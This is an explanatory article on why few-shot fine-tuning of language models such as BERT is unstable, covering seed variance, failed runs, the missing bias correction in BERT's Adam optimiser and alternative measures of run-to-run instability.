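# Why few-shot fine-tuning of language models is unstable, and why more examples sometimes give worse results

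## Fine-tuning on a few examples, and what is meant by instability

Few-shot fine-tuning adapts a general-purpose language model to one task, such as sorting emails or spotting paraphrases, by training it further on a small number of labelled examples, usually tens or hundreds. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) gives a typical range of 0 to 50 examples per class. The method is cheap and often accurate, but its results are erratic. Fine-tuning the same model twice, on the same examples and with the same settings, can produce a good classifier one time and a useless one the next. Adding examples does not always help either, and the score often rises, falls and rises again as the training set grows.

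### From pretrained model to classifier

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining sets those weights using large amounts of ordinary text. Most of the early work on instability used BERT, which Google released in 2018. As described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the training program picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage, hides most of them, and adjusts the weights so that the network guesses them better. BERT's pretraining took a million adjustments, on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and nobody had to label the text. Google Research's *Open Sourcing BERT* explains that pretraining is useful because deep networks do best with millions of annotated examples, which few tasks have, whereas the web is full of unannotated text.

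Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. The pretrained network turns a text into a vector of numbers (1,024 of them in the large version of BERT), and a new output layer, the classification head, turns that vector into an answer such as "spam" or "not spam". For K classes and a text vector C of length H, the head is a K × H matrix W, and the predicted probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax rescales any list of numbers into positive ones that sum to 1. With two classes, the head has 2,048 of the model's roughly 340 million weights (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*). The head's weights start as random numbers close to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then changes all 340 million weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a variant that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices instead.

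Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, averaged over examples. A model that gives each of two classes a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gives the correct class a probability near 1 has a loss near 0. The program processes the examples in batches of, say, 16. For each batch, it calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves them all slightly. One such update is a step, and one pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

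The size of each weight update depends on the learning rate, which normally changes during training. It rises from zero over the first tenth of the steps (warmup), then falls linearly back to zero (decay). *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) applies the standard recipe for BERT, with a peak learning rate of 0.00002, batches of 16 and three epochs. On a training set of 2,490 examples, this takes 468 steps, and the learning rate peaks at about step 47. Fine-tuning takes only minutes and a tiny fraction of the steps used in pretraining.

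Labelled data normally come in three parts. The training set supplies the batches, the development set is used to make decisions, such as which learning rate to use or which of several finished models to keep, and the test set is used for the final score. Research on instability often uses only the first two, because the test labels of the usual benchmark are not public. Mosbach and colleagues report development scores, in line with earlier work. *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) instead splits the development sets of the small tasks in half and keeps one half for testing. When someone trains several models and reports the one with the best development score, that score makes the model look a little better than it really is.

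### Runs, seeds and curves

The shot count is the number of labelled training examples per class, and n is the total number of training examples. With two equally common classes, 50 shots make n = 100. In real data, classes are seldom equally common. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, fine-tuned small models to sort one person's email by type, and the 587 training emails included only 7 offers and 8 pieces of spam. Data like these have no single shot count, so n is the better horizontal axis for a shot-count curve. Such a curve is a learning curve for small samples, which plots the score against the number of training examples.

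A run is one complete fine-tuning, from the pretrained weights to the final score. It involves random choices, such as the starting weights of the head and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices so that others can repeat them. Papers differ on whether the seed also selects the training examples. Mosbach and colleagues keep the training set fixed and vary only the training process. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) used the seed to draw the examples. It plotted curves for Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, at seven sizes from 50 to 5,000 examples, using one seed, and then repeated the runs with two more. A spread of three points "across seeds" may or may not include the effect of changing the training examples, so a reader has to check what the seed controls.

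Let S(D, s) be the score of a run with training set D and seed s. Expected performance, μ(n), is the average of S over all seeds and all possible training sets of size n. Run-to-run variance is the spread of S across repeated runs with the same settings, usually measured by a standard deviation, σ(n). Mosbach and colleagues define fine-tuning stability as this standard deviation with D held fixed. Pecher and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the influence that small random changes in data or parameters have on a model's output. The curve of expected performance is monotone if it never gets worse as examples are added, so that μ(n + 1) ≥ μ(n) for every n. Experimenters can't observe μ(n) directly, so they estimate the curve by averaging a handful of scores at each of a handful of sizes and joining the averages with a line.

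### Three small datasets

Studies of this problem often use the same few datasets, which come from the benchmark that *GLUE* (2018) introduced. The benchmark has nine English tasks, and it deliberately includes some with little training data so that a model without pretraining would struggle. The dataset sizes and class shares below come from *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023), and the baselines come from Dodge and colleagues.

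| Dataset | Question for the model | Training examples | Development examples | Most frequent class, development set | Metric | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does the second sentence follow from the first? | 2,490 | 277 | 52.7% | Accuracy | 0.53 |
| MRPC | Do the two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 408 | 68.4% | Mean of accuracy and F1 | 0.75 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,551 | 1,043 | 69.1% | Matthews correlation | 0 |

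(Mosbach and colleagues give 2,491 and 3,669 for RTE and MRPC, one too many in each case, presumably because they counted the header line of the file.)

The majority baseline is the score of a classifier that always gives the most frequent answer. A run fails if its final score is no better than this baseline. On RTE, that means an accuracy of 0.53 or less. On CoLA, where a constant answer would be right 69% of the time, researchers use the Matthews correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and on which a constant answer scores 0.

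On MRPC, always answering "same meaning" is right for 68% of the pairs and has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. Mosbach and colleagues list 0.75 as the baseline for F1 alone, but that number is the mean of the accuracy and the F1 score. This baseline is too low, because a run with an F1 of 0.78 would pass despite scoring lower than a constant answer.

None of these datasets is as small as 50 examples per class. RTE has more than 1,200 per class. To study smaller training sets, researchers use random subsets, often of 1,000 examples. Much of what is known about BERT's instability therefore concerns training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and applying it to a training set of 40 requires an additional argument.

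### The first reports

In the paper that introduced BERT, Devlin and colleagues mention in passing that fine-tuning the large version was "sometimes unstable on small datasets". They restarted fine-tuning several times from the same pretrained weights, each time with a new random head and a new order of examples, and kept the model that did best on the development set. They did not report how often fine-tuning failed or explain why. The smaller version of BERT did not need these restarts.

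A month later, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, systematically ran 20 restarts for each small task and plotted every score. Some runs, which they called degenerate, did about as well as guessing. With 5,000 examples from a film-review sentiment task, five runs were degenerate, compared with one when the model first trained on a large related dataset.

Two of their tables happen to show how much results still vary by chance after picking the best of 20 restarts. One gives the best accuracy on the full RTE training set as 70.0. The other gives 74.0 for "at most 5k" examples. RTE has only 2,490, so this is the same training set with a fresh batch of 20 restarts. Nothing in the description of the experiments explains the four-point difference. With 1,000 examples the best of 20 was 69.0, so adding the remaining 1,490 improved accuracy by either one point or five,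 depending on the table.

Larger experiments with hundreds of seeds followed in 2020, and the problem persists. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed affected the accuracy of a 35-billion-parameter model more than any change to the data or training recipe did. *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications* (2026) proposes another training algorithm meant to reduce the instability.

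### Spread at one size, and a falling average

People who call few-shot fine-tuning unstable may mean that scores vary widely from run to run at a given number of examples (σ(n) is large), or that the average score sometimes drops when examples are added (μ(n) is not monotone). Either can be true without the other. A method's scores can vary widely at every size while its average rises steadily, and a method with almost no spread can still get worse on average when the number of examples goes from 200 to 400.

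Variation between runs is easy to confuse with a real decline from adding examples, because a few runs with a large spread can produce a curve with bends in it. They can also produce a curve that looks too good. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters to pick the one true statement out of three about a photograph. With a single seed, the error rate on 1,000 test items fell from 4.9% with 2,000 training items to 3.9% with 2,348 and 3.5% with 2,600. They then retrained at each size with three new seeds, and the average error rates were 3.97%, 4.03% and 4.07%. More data had brought no measurable improvement over that range. The apparent improvement had come from one unlucky run with 2,000 items and one lucky run with 2,600. These training sets are far bigger than a few-shot one, but reading a trend from single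 runs is the same mistake at any size.

A small spread can also mean that every run failed in the same way. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, trained a multilingual version of BERT on 50 and on 200 English posts, three times each, with new examples and a new seed every time. The standard deviation was zero because all three runs had collapsed into giving the majority answer for every post. In the test set, 88% of the posts were offensive.

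Lucca's email experiment shows the kind of curve that puzzles people. The model has 0.8 billion parameters, each larger training set contains all the smaller ones, and the scores from 50 labels upwards are averages of two runs. The score for zero labels is the model's score before any fine-tuning.

| Labelled emails | 0 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 587 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.526 | 0.493 | 0.674 | 0.704 | 0.778 | 0.785 | 0.741 |

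With 50 labels, the model scored below the 0.585 it would get by always guessing the most common type of email, and slightly below its own score before training. With more labels its score rose quickly, levelled off, and then fell by more than four percentage points when the last 187 were added. The improvement between 50 and 100 labels amounts to about 24 of the 135 test emails, which is hard to put down to luck. The final drop amounts to only six emails, so it could be luck.

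That drop may be an accident of two runs and a short test, in which case it would disappear with more runs and more test emails. It may also be repeatable but caused mainly by the training schedule, because when the number of epochs is fixed, a larger training set means more steps and changes the timing of the learning rate. Or the extra examples may really lower expected performance, as they can in the pattern known as double descent. The first explanation calls for more runs, the second for another training schedule, and the third for a different method.

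## What differs between two runs, and how the difference is measured

Two runs of the same model with the same settings can differ in the head's starting weights, the order of the examples, dropout, which examples are labeled, the split into training, development and test sets, and hardware rounding errors. One seed often controls several of these, but several groups have varied them separately. Their results suggest that the variation often can't be attributed to any one source, because a seed's effect depends on everything else in the run.

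### Six sources of randomness

The head's starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. They are a tiny part of the model, but they determine its answers before training, so they influence the direction of the first updates. The order of the examples determines which ones share a batch and which ones the model trains on near the peak learning rate, when each batch changes the weights most.

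Dropout is a precaution against memorising the training examples. At every step, it zeroes randomly chosen values passing through the network, usually a tenth of them, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The same batch therefore produces a slightly different update each time.

The choice of examples matters because someone with a budget for 100 labels has to choose which 100 texts to label, and a different 100 would give a different classifier. The split determines both the training and test examples, so when it changes, a higher score may reflect an easier test rather than a better model.

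Unlike these sources of variation, differences caused by hardware can't be controlled with a seed. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and graphics processors often add them in whatever order their parallel calculations finish. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which concerns models answering prompts rather than being trained, attributes differences between repeated runs to rounding errors and nondeterministic low-level routines. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of one operation in cuDNN, a widely used library of such routines. Users can switch off the nondeterminism, but doing so made training about 15% slower.

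### The seed grids

In the founding experiment, Dodge and colleagues used separate seeds for the head's initial weights and the data order. They fine-tuned BERT-large with every combination of 25 weight seeds and 25 data-order seeds, for 625 runs each on RTE, MRPC and CoLA. On SST-2, a film-review dataset with 67,000 training examples, they used 15 seeds of each kind, for 225 runs.

| Standard deviation of the development score | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
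|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |
| Head's seed fixed (average) | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Data-order seed fixed (average) | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |

The spread on the small datasets was more than twenty times that on SST-2, partly because some runs on the small datasets failed.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the head's weights and the data order contribute comparably. In the table, neither contributes much alone. On RTE, fixing the head's seed lowers the standard deviation only from 0.069 to 0.066. Unlike standard deviations, their squares, the variances, add up across independent sources. Fixing the head's weights removes about 9% of the variance, and fixing the order removes about 6%. Even these shares are probably too high, since each seed's average rests on only 25 runs. The other 85% or so must come from particular pairings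 of a head with an order, or from something else that varied, such as dropout.

Zhang and colleagues later ran a 10 by 10 grid on RTE that also controlled dropout, using one seed for both dropout and data order. Results again varied about as much with the head's initial weights fixed as with the data order and dropout fixed.

To test whether some seeds are better than others, Dodge and colleagues compared the best and worst seed of each type on each dataset. All eight differences were statistically significant, with p-values from 0.03 down to 0.000002. But they picked the extremes after seeing the scores, and the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would typically differ with a p-value of around 0.01. After a strict (Bonferroni) correction for the 300 possible pairs, or 105 on SST-2, only two of the eight differences remain significant, those for the head's weights on MRPC and the data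 order on SST-2.

Better evidence comes from seed 12 for the head, which ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST-2. The head has the same shape for every two-class task, so this seed produces the same starting weights on all four. Its consistently high rank is hard to attribute to luck, though Dodge and colleagues left the reason to future work.

### Small differences grow

Summers and Dinneen offer an explanation of why fixing one source of randomness helps so little. They trained a small image classifier from scratch 100 times for each source, varying only that source. The standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when they varied the starting weights, 0.25 for the data order and 0.22 for the cuDNN routines. It was 0.26 when they varied everything at once, so the effects of the sources were not additive.

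They then changed a single weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three epochs, the altered model's accuracy was 41.3% and the original's was 30.9%. Both ended at about 90%, but when the researchers repeated the experiment with other weights, the final scores varied about as much as with any other source of randomness. Training magnifies a tiny difference until the two runs differ about as much as runs that started with nothing in common. A small language model, also trained from scratch, gave similar results.

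If fine-tuning works the same way, fixing the head's starting weights does little to reduce the variation between runs if the data order still varies. This is consistent with the seed grids. It might also explain why earlier studies of neural networks disagree. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) cites some that found that starting weights matter more than data order and one that found the opposite.

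Fixing every seed may not be enough to make two runs give the same result. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, fine-tuned phi-1.5, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, on 170,000 commonsense questions, using a form of LoRA that stores most of the pretrained weights at low precision. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds. The training did not use deterministic routines, and Islam concludes that the error bars measured this nondeterminism and not the effect of the seed.

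The values 0.24 and 0.25 are so close partly by luck. A standard deviation from three runs is very imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.5. Islam reports a case where the variance of one method's scores seemed to be 71 times that of another with three runs per method, but 1.2 times with six. It is also unclear how far the result applies to few-shot training. A run with 50 examples, batches of 16 and three epochs takes only 12 steps, and neither experiment tests whether rounding errors can grow that fast.

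### Averaging over everything else

One way to measure a single source of variation is to vary it and hold the others fixed. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this with 200 runs per source on five tasks, including BERT on RTE and SST-2. Resampling the data caused the largest spread in results. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much spread, about the same as changing the data order. But resampling also changed the test examples, and the spread it caused was close to what chance alone would produce with a test set of that size.

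Another weakness of holding the other factors fixed is that the result depends on the setting at which they are fixed. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) gives an example from BERT on CoLA, scored by F1. With everything else fixed at one arbitrary setting, changing the head's starting weights gave a standard deviation of 2.48 points, more than the 1.47 from varying everything at once. Averaged over 100 settings of everything else, the standard deviation from changing the starting weights was 1.06.

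Their method does this averaging systematically. To measure the effect of data order, for example, it goes as follows:

1. Pick a random setting for everything except data order. Train ten models with ten different orders, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of their scores.
2. Do the same with 99 more settings of everything else. This gives a table with 100 rows and ten columns, or 1,000 runs.
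3. Average the 100 standard deviations. The result is the contributed standard deviation, meaning the spread that data order causes.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 100 means. This is the mitigated standard deviation, meaning the spread that everything else causes.
5. Train another 1,000 models with everything varying, and take the standard deviation of their scores as the overall figure.

The importance score is then

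importance = (contributed − mitigated) / overall.

Here is a miniature version with invented scores, three orders and three settings of everything else:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 77 | 69 | 73 | 73 | 4 |
| Setting B | 73 | 77 | 75 | 75 | 2 |
| Setting C | 77 | 74 | 80 | 77 | 3 |

The contributed standard deviation is (4 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 3. The mitigated standard deviation is that of 73, 75 and 77, which is 2. If a separate batch of runs gives an overall standard deviation of 3.2, the importance of data order is (3 − 2) / 3.2 ≈ 0.31. No order is best in every setting, since order 2 is the best in B but the worst in A and C. Someone who tried only setting B would have underestimated the effect of data order.

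Pecher and colleagues applied this to the smaller ("base") versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a model that resembles BERT. Each run had 1,000 labelled examples, of which 200 served as development data, and they switched the hardware to deterministic routines. These are the importance scores for BERT, with the overall standard deviation in points of F1:

| Dataset (classes) | Overall | Choice of examples | Data split | Head's weights | Data order |
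|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2) | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| CoLA (2) | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| MRPC (2) | 2.92 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| AG News (4) | 1.24 | 0.16 | 0.63 | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| TREC (6) | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.63 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| SNIPS (7) | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.62 | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| DB-Pedia (14) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.55 |

Across both models and all seven datasets, the data split averaged 0.52 and the choice of examples averaged 0.34. On the two-class datasets, data order averaged 0.25 and the head's weights averaged 0.19, but both were mostly below zero on the other datasets.

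On SST-2 and MRPC, all four factors score above zero. Pecher and colleagues treat any such score as important, reasoning that the factor then contributes as much as all the others combined, but four factors can't each outweigh the other three. All four scores can be positive because the contributed standard deviation includes joint effects. If the best data order depends on the head's weights, the method counts that dependence under both data order and the head. Four positive scores therefore suggest strong interactions, as do the seed grids.

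The high scores for the two data factors need some caution too, because changing either one also changed the test examples. The random choice that picked the labelled examples also picked the 1,000 examples for each test. At BERT's 87% accuracy on SST-2, randomly choosing that many test examples produces a standard deviation of about one point by itself, as much as the entire overall spread. It is therefore hard to say how much of the 0.49 and 0.59 is a real effect of the training data.

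BERT's scores suggest that the head's weights and data order matter less when there are more classes, but RoBERTa's show no consistent trend for the head's weights. The number of classes may not explain BERT's pattern, because the datasets with more than two classes also got ten epochs of training instead of five, and BERT scored above 97% on two of them. The choice of examples would presumably matter more with 50 labelled examples instead of 1,000, but this experiment doesn't test that.

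### Equal scores, different answers

All of these experiments measure the spread of a score, but two classifiers can have the same score and still behave differently. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, give the extreme case of two models that each classify half of the test examples correctly, but opposite halves. The standard deviation of their accuracy is zero, although they disagree on every example.

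A simple alternative is pairwise disagreement, which is the share of test examples on which two runs give different answers, averaged over all pairs of runs. In a two-class task, two runs disagree on an example exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If both runs have the same accuracy a, and a is at least one half, their disagreement can be anything from 0 to 2(1 − a). Two models with 90% accuracy can therefore disagree on up to 20% of examples.

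Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured both kinds of variation with ten seeds per task. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-large, and used LoRA for Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about three billion parameters. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, MultiRC whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, and QQP whether two questions are equivalent. (The paper calls its measure of spread a variance, but the formula takes the square root, so it is a standard deviation.)

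| Model and task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Answers that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, WiC | 68.6 | 2.77 | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, WiC | 68.7 | 1.58 | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MultiRC | 80.1 | 0.57 | 13.3% |
| RoBERTa-large, QQP | 92.0 | 0.06 | 4.4% |

On MultiRC, two Llama runs typically differ by about 0.6 points in accuracy, but they give different answers to 13% of the questions. Nearly half of these changes are from wrong to right and the rest are from right to wrong, so they almost cancel out in the score. On average, each run gets 80% of the questions right, but two runs are both right on only 73.5%. This matters to anyone who uses a classifier to decide individual cases, because retraining it with another seed changes many of the decisions but leaves the reported accuracy about the same.

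Even without fine-tuning, two runs of a model can give different answers but have similar average accuracy. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), ten runs of an already trained text-generating model, LLaDA-1.5, gave identical results when the seed was the same. Changing the seed altered 12% of its answers on one commonsense test, with no clear change in average accuracy.

Du and Nguyen examined six alternatives to the standard deviation, one of which is disagreement. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic from studies of human raters, corrects agreement for chance, since two runs that both nearly always answer "same meaning" will often agree even if neither has learned anything. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the models' probabilities, so it distinguishes a run that gives an answer 51% probability from one that gives it 99%. The other three are linear CKA (centred kernel alignment),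 orthogonal Procrustes distance and SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). They compare the vectors inside the networks layer by layer, ignoring differences such as a rotation of the whole space.

In practice, kappa added little. On RTE, BERT's instability was 13.9 by kappa (subtracted from 1 and multiplied by 100) and 13.8 by plain disagreement. When two answers are about equally common, the usual formula for kappa should make the first figure about twice the second, so the correction for chance seems to have had almost no effect in these results.

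Nobody knows the true instability of fine-tuning, so Du and Nguyen used two main checks to test measures of it. First, they raised the learning rate until 9 to 13 of every 20 runs failed, and compared the failed runs with the successful ones. Earlier work had found that failed runs receive very small updates, so they should stay close to the pretrained model and therefore to each other. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance showed this, but SVCCA did not in the lower layers, so they dropped it. Du and Nguyen acknowledge that this check depends on its assumption about failed runs. Second, they recalculated every measure on four random halves of the test set, and the results barely changed.

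The choice of measure can change which training method looks most stable. Du and Nguyen compared standard fine-tuning of BERT on MRPC with four methods meant to stabilise it, using ten runs each. One was Mixout, which randomly resets parts of the network to their pretrained state during training. Mixout was the most stable of the five by standard deviation, at 0.7 points of F1 against 1.2 for standard fine-tuning. By disagreement it was second worst, at 8.8%, where the five methods ranged from 7.1% to 9.1%. With only ten runs, a gap between 0.7 and 1.2 could easily be chance, so the ranking by standard deviation is weak evidence. More generally, they found that the measures agree less when runs are fairly stable than when they vary a lot. They suggest starting with the standard deviation and adding finer measures when it is low.

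A high standard deviation can also mislead, because it suggests scores scattered around an average. Bui and colleagues used two benchmarks that both include RTE. On one version of RTE, RoBERTa-large had an average accuracy of 85.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and on the other it had an average of 72.9 with a standard deviation of 16.7. Four failed runs at 52.7, the score for always giving the most frequent answer, and six good runs at about 86 would produce almost exactly the second pair of numbers, even though no run would have scored near 72.9. These scores would also fit the average agreement of 70% between runs.

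## Why some runs fail to learn, and what prevents it

Failed runs cause most of the spread in the early BERT results. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on CoLA with the standard recipe and 25 seeds, the average score was 45.6 out of 100 and the standard deviation was 25.6. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. Six failed runs at 0 and nineteen good ones at 60 would produce these numbers.

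In 2020, Mosbach and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues independently traced the failures to the early part of training. Both found a flaw in the optimiser, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. The version that came with BERT made the early updates several times too large. Software libraries have since fixed this, but it affected many of the results published between 2018 and 2020. Runs can still fail in the same way if something else makes the early updates too large.

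### The step missing from BERT's optimiser

For each batch, the training program calculates the gradient of every weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The simplest optimiser moves each weight in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the gradient. BERT's optimiser is a variant of a more elaborate method called Adam. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square:

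mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

Here t is the number of the step. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and v the last thousand. The weight θ then moves by the first average divided by the square root of the second, scaled by the learning rate α:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)  (uncorrected)

The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero.

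Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too small. If the gradient were always g, then after t steps m would be (1 − β₁ᵗ)g and v would be (1 − β₂ᵗ)g². Kingma and Ba therefore divide each average by its missing factor before using it, which they call bias correction:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ),  v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − α · m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)  (corrected)

With the correction, a weight seldom moves by much more than α in one step, however large the gradients are. BERT's optimiser left the correction out. Because v is in the denominator and catches up much more slowly than m, the resulting updates are too large. Ignoring ε, they exceed the corrected ones by a factor of

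R(t) = (1 − β₁ᵗ) / √(1 − β₂ᵗ).

| Step t | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 0.9ᵗ | 0.100 | 0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| √(1 − 0.999ᵗ) | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.309 | 0.795 |
| R(t) | 3.2 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

The factor peaks at 6.6 on step 12, when m has mostly recovered from starting at zero and v has barely begun to, then slowly shrinks. It depends only on the step number and the two β settings, so it is the same for every dataset.

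Fine-tuning on a small dataset ends long before the factor gets close to 1. The standard recipe takes 468 steps on RTE, and even at the last step the updates are 1.6 times too large. Warmup keeps the first updates small, but it ends at step 47, when the factor is still 4.6, so a nominal peak learning rate of 0.00002 acts like one of about 0.00009. In a 12-step run on 50 examples, the factor is never below 3.2.

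The missing correction hardly matters on a large dataset. In MNLI, a three-way version of the RTE task with 393,000 sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 32, so three epochs take about 37,000 steps, and the factor has fallen to 1.01 by the time warmup ends. Their average accuracy was 86.9% with the correction and 87.0% without it.

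In 2014, Kingma and Ba trained a small image-generating network with and without Adam's bias correction. Without it, training became unstable when β₂ was close to 1, especially in the first few epochs. BERT's variant of Adam, which omits the correction, nevertheless spread from Google's code to at least six other software packages. One of them, Hugging Face's Transformers library, changed its default to the corrected version on 11 July 2019, nine months after the BERT paper appeared. Some researchers kept using the old version, which affected results including the seed grids that Dodge and colleagues published in 2020. According to *Simplifying Adam* (Laing and Orvieto, 2025), practical implementations of Adam now always include the correction.

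### Fifty seeds with and without it

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large with 50 seeds for each version of the optimiser on RTE, MRPC, CoLA and STS-B, a dataset for rating how similar two sentences are. Without the correction, 48% of the RTE runs scored below 55% accuracy. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 52.5% on their RTE test set of 139 sentence pairs, so none of these runs beat that baseline by more than three pairs.

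With the correction, the scores varied much less on all four datasets. In a separate batch of 20 corrected runs on RTE, the average accuracy was 69.5% and the standard deviation was 2.5 points. None of these runs can have failed, because a single failure would have pushed the standard deviation above 3.5. The uncorrected runs also had a higher average loss on the training examples, so they had failed to learn the training data rather than memorising it without learning anything general.

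Mosbach and colleagues compared the two versions on RTE with BERT, RoBERTa, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT whose layers share their weights. The correction clearly helped BERT and ALBERT but made less difference to RoBERTa. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't mention, is that the RoBERTa runs used β₂ = 0.98 instead of 0.999. This makes v catch up much faster, so the factor R starts at 0.7 and never rises above 1.6. The correction helped most in the models whose updates were most oversized, as one would expect if oversized updates cause the failures. RoBERTa differs from the other models in further ways, though, so this is only supporting evidence.

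### Inside a failed run

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss of ten failed runs on RTE. In all ten it stayed near 0.69, the level of pure guessing, throughout training.

They then compared the gradients of a failed run and a successful one, layer by layer. Training calculates gradients backwards from the output, so the signal reaching each layer has passed through all the layers above it. In the failed run, the gradients were reasonably large in the top layers but close to zero in the lower ones, a problem known as vanishing gradients. The successful run also had small gradients at first, but they began to grow at around step 70 and ended up nearly a hundred times as large as those of the failed run. RoBERTa and ALBERT showed the same contrast.

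The usual way to prevent vanishing gradients is to choose starting weights that keep signals at a constant size as they pass through the network. This doesn't work for fine-tuning, because replacing the pretrained weights would destroy what the model learned.

Adam compensates for small gradients unless they are far smaller than ε, which Mosbach and colleagues set to 10⁻⁶. Normally, if all of a weight's gradients are a hundred times smaller, m and √v both shrink a hundredfold and the update stays the same. But a weight with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves at about 1% of the normal speed. That may be why most layers of the failed models barely changed during training, while the top layers, whose gradients stayed large, changed dramatically.

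To see whether a failed run could have recovered, Mosbach and colleagues mapped the loss around it. Let θₚ be the pretrained weights, θ_f those of a failed run and θₛ those of a successful one. These three points define a plane, and any point on it has the form

θₚ + a(θ_f − θₚ) + b(θₛ − θₚ).

The pretrained model is at a = b = 0, the failed one at a = 1, b = 0, and the successful one at a = 0, b = 1. Mosbach and colleagues calculated the loss on 128 training examples at 1,600 points of this plane. The failed run ended in a valley with high loss and small gradients, and a ridge separated this valley from the one the successful run reached. Maps for RTE, MRPC and CoLA looked similar. A plane is a two-dimensional slice of a space with 340 million dimensions, so there could be a way around the ridge that the maps don't show. But the maps do fit the flat loss curves, since the small gradients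 in the high-loss valley would do little to move a run out of it.

The evidence that oversized updates lead to vanishing gradients is that making the early updates smaller prevents most of the failures. Neither group traced how oversized updates make the gradients vanish.

### Forgetting as a rival explanation

Before 2020, researchers usually blamed the failures on small training sets or on catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. Mosbach and colleagues found that few runs on small training sets failed if they trained for as many steps as runs on the full set. Forgetting was harder to rule out as the cause because it does happen.

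Lee, Cho and Kang (2019) suspected that their stabilising method, Mixout, worked by reducing forgetting. They tested this directly only on images, by training a small network on one collection of handwritten digits and fine-tuning it on another. Accuracy on the first collection fell from 99.2% to about 72% with Mixout, and to 4 to 10 points lower than that with dropout. This shows that Mixout can reduce forgetting, but not that forgetting makes BERT fail.

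Mosbach and colleagues looked for forgetting in BERT. They took models from three failed and three successful RTE runs and measured how well each could still do its pretraining task, guessing hidden words, on Wikipedia text. Then they restored the pretrained weights one layer at a time, starting from the top, and measured again after each layer. The failed models had become much worse at guessing words, but restoring about 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover this ability. The successful models had also forgotten, in roughly the same layers, but much less.

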